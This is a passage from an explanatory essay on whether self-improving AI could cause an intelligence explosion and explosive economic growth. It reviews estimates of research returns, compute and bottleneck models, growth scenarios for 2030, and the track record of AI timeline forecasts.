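Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and the threshold is 1. In the table above, β = 0.8 gives returns of 1.25 and β = 1.2 gives 0.83. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares a new estimate with earlier ones, and the estimates fall both above and below 1.

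| What improved | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (new estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The new figure comes from dividing the growth in efficiency on fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth in staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the pole would be nearly 23 years away if returns were 1.07 and less than three years away if they were 2.52. There would be no pole if returns were 0.45.

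Counting only staff as research effort probably makes the returns look too high. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) recommend weighting every input by its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff accounted for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, a rough calculation with the same efficiency figure would give returns of about 0.85, enough of a drop to bring them below the threshold.

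The efficiency figure is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, and the tenfold figure would push the returns well above 1 again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that all this progress happened while computing grew rapidly. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from added chips, and it would disappear in a loop that ran on software alone.

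The simple model also wrongly treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

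On this account, the returns on capability are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of simulated combinations of inputs. That figure reflects only how widely the published inputs vary, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulation also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, which may be the tightest limits.

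### Chips, experiments and ceilings

AI research uses an enormous amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of models, while the rest went to experiments and other work that never directly reached a released product. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

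How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, meaning how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) centres its model on this elasticity. If it is 0.5 and the two inputs start at one unit each with equal weight, ten times as many researchers would raise research output by a factor of 1.8, and infinitely many would only double it. With an elasticity above 1, extra researchers could raise output without limit. Estimates of the elasticity are inconclusive, ranging from no substitution to easy substitution.

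Researchers could work around part of the computing shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists better extrapolation from small experiments, software that runs each experiment with less computing, and approaches that need less computing or no experiments. More efficient algorithms also get more out of existing chips, so the shortage limits research somewhat less as A rises. It would probably still limit work on questions that only a full-scale training run can answer.

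Thorstad argues that bottlenecks can limit how much a process speeds up. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole runs at most ten times faster. That would be a large gain, but not an explosion unless AI later took over the last tenth as well.

Software efficiency may also have a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a software explosion starting from GPT-6 could yield a 100,000-fold gain, though diminishing returns might end it sooner. In the worked example with β = 0.8, a gain that large takes about 83 months, by which time a doubling takes five or six weeks. The process would therefore reach the ceiling ten months before the pole. Forethought notes that if the software loop proves too weak on its own, better chip designs could still strengthen it, though with longer delays.

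### The time for one round

Most of these models understate the effect of delays. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a detailed simulation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It modeled the transition from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition took about 12 years if AI didn't help with research and about 5 if it did. But the simulation left out several delays in training and deploying AI, and such delays recur in every round of a feedback loop.

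The usual equations treat AI improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. Suppose it is fixed at three months, and that in each round a system of ability A adds A² to its ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after fifteen months. Under the continuous version of the same rule, ability reaches infinity after three months. With separate rounds, ability stays finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

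A true singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, meet this condition. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they never produce a pole. Ord proves that a pole appears exactly when the total time is finite and the total improvement is infinite, so the improvement per round doesn't have to grow.

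The generation time seems very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that surrounds it, but these change only a small part of the system. Designing a better training method takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. In the example with β = 0.8, the nineteenth doubling would have to take less than a month. If each round brought one doubling and no round could be shorter than a month, growth would settle into one doubling per month.

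Ord expects something like this sequence: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration as machines take over the work, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. Growth that never reaches infinity in finite time could still be far too fast for people to follow. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years' worth of research each year.

This result also limits what early measurements can show. Suppose an AI system's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would never become infinite at a finite date, though many people would take the early figures for a hyperbola. Whether growth is heading for such a date depends on all the later rounds, which nobody can measure in advance.

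### AI in the laboratory in 2026

AI already helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. AI companies report that it speeds up their research, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that each publishes different statistics. Anthropic has gone further than most by dividing its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far AI has automated it. The company published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has yet to automate.

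The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the researcher at most about 1.4 times as productive. The researcher would still have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration, with no more people or chips, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is about three-fifths of the threshold, and the effect has been getting stronger.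 Both numbers are very uncertain, and engineers may overestimate their own productivity gains.

The 9% estimate is compatible with the returns of 1.07 because it applies to laboratories where people still do much of the research. Present trends would eventually lead to returns of 1.07 if AI kept taking over more of that work.

METR's time horizons give another estimate of how fast that is happening. *Efficiency vs Capability* assumes that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. If so, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, people would keep only about 8% of their present share of the work after a year. That looks too fast, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas researchers spend much of their year on loosely defined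 projects. Also, only about 46% of the growth in horizons came from better software, so with a fixed stock of chips the horizon would double about every 285 days.

Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would show only that AI could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality.

Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, and so could progress in much of mathematics and programming.

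Some checkable work, such as making training code run faster, directly speeds up AI research. Timing the code shows at once whether a change has worked. But code that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Testing a new model design is much more expensive, because it may require a large training run. If AI speeds up only the first kind of work, the resulting spurt of progress ends when the second kind becomes the bottleneck.

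When AI proves a new theorem, it shows that AI can find new results by reasoning when every attempt can be checked. The proof speeds up AI research directly only if AI systems can use the result, as with the faster method of multiplying matrices that an AI system found in 2022. Most theorems have no such use. The skill that produced them could still help indirectly if it also helps AI choose which experiments are worth running, but that is much harder to check.

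## Would self-improving AI make the whole economy grow explosively?

Even if AI did speed up AI research, economic growth might barely change. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Over the same period, American income per person kept growing by roughly 2% a year. A bakery needs flour, ovens and someone to open the shop, and a cheaper computer replaces none of them. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs.

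### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus reduces the economy to two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers and software:

Y = F(AK, L)

Y is output, L is labour and K is the stock of information capital. A is the productivity of that capital, which rises at a constant rate h. The economy invests a fixed share s of its output in new capital, so K grows at the rate sY/K if we ignore wear and tear. Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

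growth rate of Y = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

Here n is the growth rate of labour, and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, α equals the capital share. Because AK grows much faster than L, the long-run result depends on how α changes, which depends on the elasticity of substitution.

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes abundant and so cheap that its share of income, α, falls towards zero. Growth then falls towards n, so output per person eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth settles at n + hα/(1 − α). With a capital share of one third and computers improving by 10% a year, that is 5% a year plus the growth of labour.

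If the elasticity is above 1, firms replace labour with computing so readily that α rises towards 1. Labour then hardly affects output, which becomes proportional to AK. As A grows, each unit of capital yields more output, which pays for more capital. The growth rate becomes h + scA, where c is a constant. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate rises without limit.

The table shows how much the elasticity matters. It starts with one unit of each input, equally weighted, and then increases only effective information capital, AK.

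| Effective information capital | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 1.25 | Capital share, elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 17 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 650 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 42,000 | 94% |

Nordhaus simulated the last case, with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth passed 200% a year, the top of the chart, after about 70 years. The growth rate rises exponentially with time, but output, though enormous, is finite at every date, so this still isn't a finite-time singularity.

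Wages also grow faster and faster, reaching 200% a year by year 80. With this elasticity they grow four-fifths as fast as output, so labour's share shrinks towards zero even as each worker becomes extremely rich. That result depends on people remaining a distinct and scarce input. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines learn to do all work within twenty years. Growth reaches about 18% a year, but wages fall by about 85%, because nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

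The wait would be much longer than seventy years if capital improved more slowly. Nordhaus tested American data for signs of this path and concluded that the Singularity was not near. But the elasticity can change, as he acknowledges, since it describes what machines can replace at present. AI that learned to do new kinds of work would raise it, so past measurements may be a poor guide to an economy with much more capable AI.

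### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes three ways in which AI that can do most or all human work could push economic growth above 30% a year.

One is the feedback loop that Roodman pointed to, in which an economy reinvests its output in everything that produces more, including ideas. Doubling workers and machines would roughly double output even without new ideas, so doubling research as well should more than double it. Labour normally interrupts this loop, because a richer country can't buy more workers the way it buys machines. If AI does the work, the country can expand its workforce by buying more AI.

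Growth accelerates if two exponents add up to more than 1. One measures how output responds to more capital, now including AI workers, and the other how technology responds to more research. Erdil and Besiroglu use data on the American economy to set the research exponent at 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. The exponent on capital then only has to exceed 0.68. If it were 0.9, doubling all the inputs would multiply output by about 2.3, and growth would be hyperbolic. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a software explosion, because the economy can also build more chips, factories and power stations.

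Growth could also explode without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to build. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a computer would have to match the brain's computing rate, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, one such worker would cost about $15,000. If it were as productive as an average American worker, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. Rich countries have often saved that much. But at $60,000 per AI worker, their formula requires a saving rate of about 53%, and nobody knows how much computing is needed to replace a person or how much robots would add to the cost. Saving could also change in response to automation. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth is 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending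 on that response.

Their remaining argument needs neither a feedback loop nor complete automation. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a surge in growth even if people still had to do the rest. Suppose automation eventually quadrupled output. This would add less than 3% a year to growth if spread over fifty years, about 15% a year over ten, and about 32% a year over five. The surge would end once the gain had been made, unless AI had taken over more tasks by then.

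Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and a preference for things made by people. They find none of them decisive. They consider regulation one of the more serious, but using it to restrain growth would require lasting worldwide coordination while AI became cheaper to train. Many of the other objections, they say, lack numbers. For example, critics who invoke physical limits rarely calculate how much an economy could grow before reaching them. This criticism is fair, though an obstacle nobody has measured may still be large. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century, but warn against much confidence in that estimate.

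Epoch AI later built a larger model, GATE, which links investment in AI to automation and then to output. It includes bottlenecks between tasks, so its builders expected explosive growth to require nearly complete automation. But Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Growth above 30% a year required automating 50–70% of tasks. They then tried more pessimistic assumptions, in which AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI could ever do, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive at around full automation.

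GATE's other results are a reason to distrust these numbers. With its standard settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the best level of investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. It would be strange for investors to make so large a mistake with so much money at stake, though they may have invested far too little. The model leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots to do physical work, both of which would slow growth, as well as general improvements in technology, which would speed it up. I have more confidence in the finding that partial automation can matter a great deal than in any of GATE's dates.

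### What would have to go right

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, and they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect years in the 2030s when the economy doubles.

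Moll and Imas recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Someone who thinks we will be twice as rich is forecasting growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Because growth would have to speed up from its present 2%, it would later have to exceed these rates to reach either level on time.

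This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it can't show that a growth rate is impossible, because ordinary growth also leads to startling levels of output. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, points out that another century of growth at 3.5% a year would make the world economy about thirty times as large, which would require profound changes.

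For double-digit growth, Moll and Imas say, five assumptions must all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, and do not shift their spending to things it can't fully produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

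The assumption about spending covers several obstacles. Some goods need scarce materials. Some jobs are too messy to hand over to AI even when it can do most of their tasks, as Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues. Other jobs are valuable partly because a person does them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas called these the relational sector and suggested they would be among the scarce things in an automated economy.

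The five assumptions aren't independent, since AI capable of automating most of the economy could probably do most research too. That makes all five more likely to hold together than if they were independent, in which case a 70% chance for each would give only a 17% chance for all five. It also isn't clear that all five are necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with cheap AI workers gives growth above 30% with no improvement in technology. The assumptions about automation and spending matter most, and they amount to a single assumption that people run out of valuable things that only people can do.

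Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% annual growth as a more reasonable baseline, though they say it isn't a forecast. Even that would be more than twice the current rate.

Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he loses if inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter through the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. In total, participants have staked $240,000 against explosive growth and $60,000 on it.

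Odds of four to one imply a 20% chance of such growth. That figure is an imprecise measure of anyone's beliefs, because those betting on fast growth would be paid in a much richer country, where an extra dollar would presumably matter less. A win for Moll also wouldn't show that the 4–5% baseline was right, because Moll would win even if output per person grew by 12% a year from 2029 onwards.

### Bottlenecks

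The economist Benjamin Jones made the bottleneck argument in detail when he reviewed Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours. Yet such machines now have a modest effect on GDP, because corn has become cheap. Agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of per cent. As people get better at producing something, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the things they are still bad at producing come to dominate the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

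Nordhaus looked for the same pattern in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, but this cost disease has so far slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year. Information technology was an exception, since its share rose as its prices fell.

Benjamin Jones adds that automating a task isn't always enough to produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might worsen traffic. To shorten the trip, someone has to invent and build a faster way to travel. Pilots and airline owners might also try to stop an invention that made their skills and aircraft worthless.

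How much bottlenecks limit growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share S of the economy, while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − S))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity and is below 1.

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
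|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

Benjamin Jones told Davidson that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson replied that output would quadruple with a standard value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both calculations can be right, since Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 and Davidson's to 0.67. GATE uses about 0.61. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI.

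The examples for software and cognitive work come from Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which uses an elasticity of 0.3. Their calculation leaves the output of all other work unchanged, which seems too pessimistic. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If they doubled the number of workers in those jobs and were as good at them as the existing workers, output would rise by about 48% under the same formula, instead of 19%. Many of them would do the new jobs badly at first, so the true figure might be somewhere in between, and the gain would still be a one-off.

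Davidson's more important reply is that AI could move on to other kinds of work. Once people had all the therapy, tuition and legal advice they wanted, the same AI systems could work on drugs that extend life, or direct robots on building sites. A combine harvester does one job extremely well but can't learn another, so the history of farming may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that can. Benjamin Jones answers that experiments and construction would still take time, and that political resistance would still cause delays. Davidson grants that the political delays could be long, but expects a region that allowed automation to grow so fast that others would follow.

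Charles Jones and Tonetti also tried to simulate the spread of automation to new tasks. They first estimated that if businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity would have been lost, even if machines had kept improving at the old tasks. This estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in which years, a step they call heroic.

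They then simulated two versions of this process. If automation continues as it has in the private sector as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential work always needs a person. The second version starts with the economy growing by 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is best read as an extreme case.

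Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even this case has automation arriving too late, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to bottlenecks. Past rates of automation can't settle that disagreement, because the optimists predict a break from them. Evidence that AI is quickly taking over the tasks that still hold back everything else would support their forecast. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), notes that bottlenecks offer less protection against harm. A process that needs every link can stop when someone breaks one, so a misused AI could do great damage long before AI made growth explosive.

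### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the United States by 2030. Its model treats the economy as a large number of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI can help people with cognitive tasks or do the tasks itself. Displaced workers take time to find other jobs, often in occupations they don't know.

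| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
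| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and creates one new task for people for every two it automates. In the substantial scenario, it affects 12%. In the extreme scenario, it affects 30%, more than doubles productivity on those tasks, usually works without a person, and creates no new tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and fast adoption.

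Electricians and nurses do well in the extreme scenario because their work becomes scarce compared with what AI produces. Office workers lose both jobs and pay. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45% of an economy that is a third larger instead of 60% of the original one. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Unemployment is higher than the peak of just under 10% that followed the 2008 financial crisis, while growth of 15.4% is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

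Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, which all start from the same position in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Anthropic, which published the work, has an interest in how people see AI's effects, but it also reports outside economists' doubts. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible.

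The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, recessions, financial crises, changes in government policy and possible catastrophes. It also omits the possibility that mass layoffs would reduce spending and so cause further layoffs. Although the extreme scenario probably needs self-improving AI, the model contains very little of the feedback that would make growth explosive. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in that scenario, because physical work still limits research, and Korinek and colleagues say their model can't generate a singularity. The 15.4% comes mainly from automating a lot of work in a few years, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's surge. Growth would slow again once AI had taken over all the cognitive work it could do, unless robots or faster research then made it possible to automate the rest of the economy.

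## What dates do forecasters give, and how have earlier dates fared?

People have been predicting when machines will become intelligent since at least 1950, and some of those dates have passed. In 1950, Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would fool 30% of judges in a typed conversation (Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, 2012), but computers took roughly two decades longer to do so.

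### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In a passage that Vinge later quoted, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but Good claimed only better than even odds, and forecasts made with 60% confidence should fail four times in ten. This one failure would count heavily against him only if he had claimed something like 95%.

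In 1993, Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, which meant by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated this window in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a talk, and thought the world was still on schedule. The notes describe creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. AI has now solved mathematical problems that defeated people for decades, but it doesn't meet that description, so the thirty-year forecast has failed. The 2030 limit is still four years away.

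Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, computer hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and no machine would ever "wake up". Hardware kept improving, so the forecast passed this test.

Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, and neither forecast has been settled. He judges the first by whether a computer can pass the Turing test. Language models already pass five-minute versions, but his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. The 2045 forecast has no comparable test. Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions have a mixed record. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also expected people to dictate most of their text in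 2009, but nearly everyone was still typing then.

### Ninety-five predictions

Three famous forecasters are a small sample. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If someone dated only superintelligence, or an AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

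The predictions of AI's arrival that Armstrong and Sotala studied often differed by fifty years or more. Just over a third gave a date between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed were also concentrated in that range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that futurists expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

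Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs', came from an error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they misread a spreadsheet column as separating 62 experts from 33 non-experts. The column recorded how each person had reached a date, and marked the predictions that relied on expert authority alone. Good, Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made this mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

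| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Futurists and people trying to build general AI often predict that AI is about twenty years away. Other AI researchers seem much less likely to do so, although the groups are small.

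This habit may come partly from who chooses to publish, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014, yet the collection counts the whole survey as one prediction.

A predicted date can stay twenty years away even when the reasoning is sound. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year should always put the median arrival date twenty years ahead, and should move it a year later after each year without AI. But Armstrong and Sotala found that some predictors relied only on a feeling.

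There are still good reasons to distrust expert judgement here. People learn to forecast well by repeating similar tasks and soon finding out whether they were right, but the first arrival of human-level AI is a one-time event. Armstrong and Sotala add that managers can estimate how long a lot of hard work will take, but hardly anyone can predict when a new idea will come. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, conclude from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than experts' unaided judgement.

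### The record since 2024

Forecasters now get quick feedback on smaller steps, such as test scores and company revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

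Todd had made the same kind of mistake. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math questions, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizons looked too low by early March.

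Heads of AI companies have tended to err in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions, of which five have been settled. Four missed their dates:

- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
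- the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021

The ledger includes only the most prominent predictions, so it isn't a fair sample. Its grades are also pass or fail, so a prediction that comes true six months late gets the same grade as one that never comes true. Todd estimates that developments company leaders said would arrive within six months have usually taken six to 18 months.

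Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities have still been roughly right about its effect on the economy so far. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. This is a reason not to infer a date for explosive growth from a forecast date for a new AI ability.

### Dates for different events

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The group's newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting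 and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Many of these forecasters use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI that roughly matches people in every area, but they define it differently.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
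| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI, with no shared definition | Within five years |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI, as a single system that passes a long Turing test and written exams and can assemble a model car | February 2033 |
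| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

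Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and its median changes as people update their forecasts. A reader quoted its figure in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

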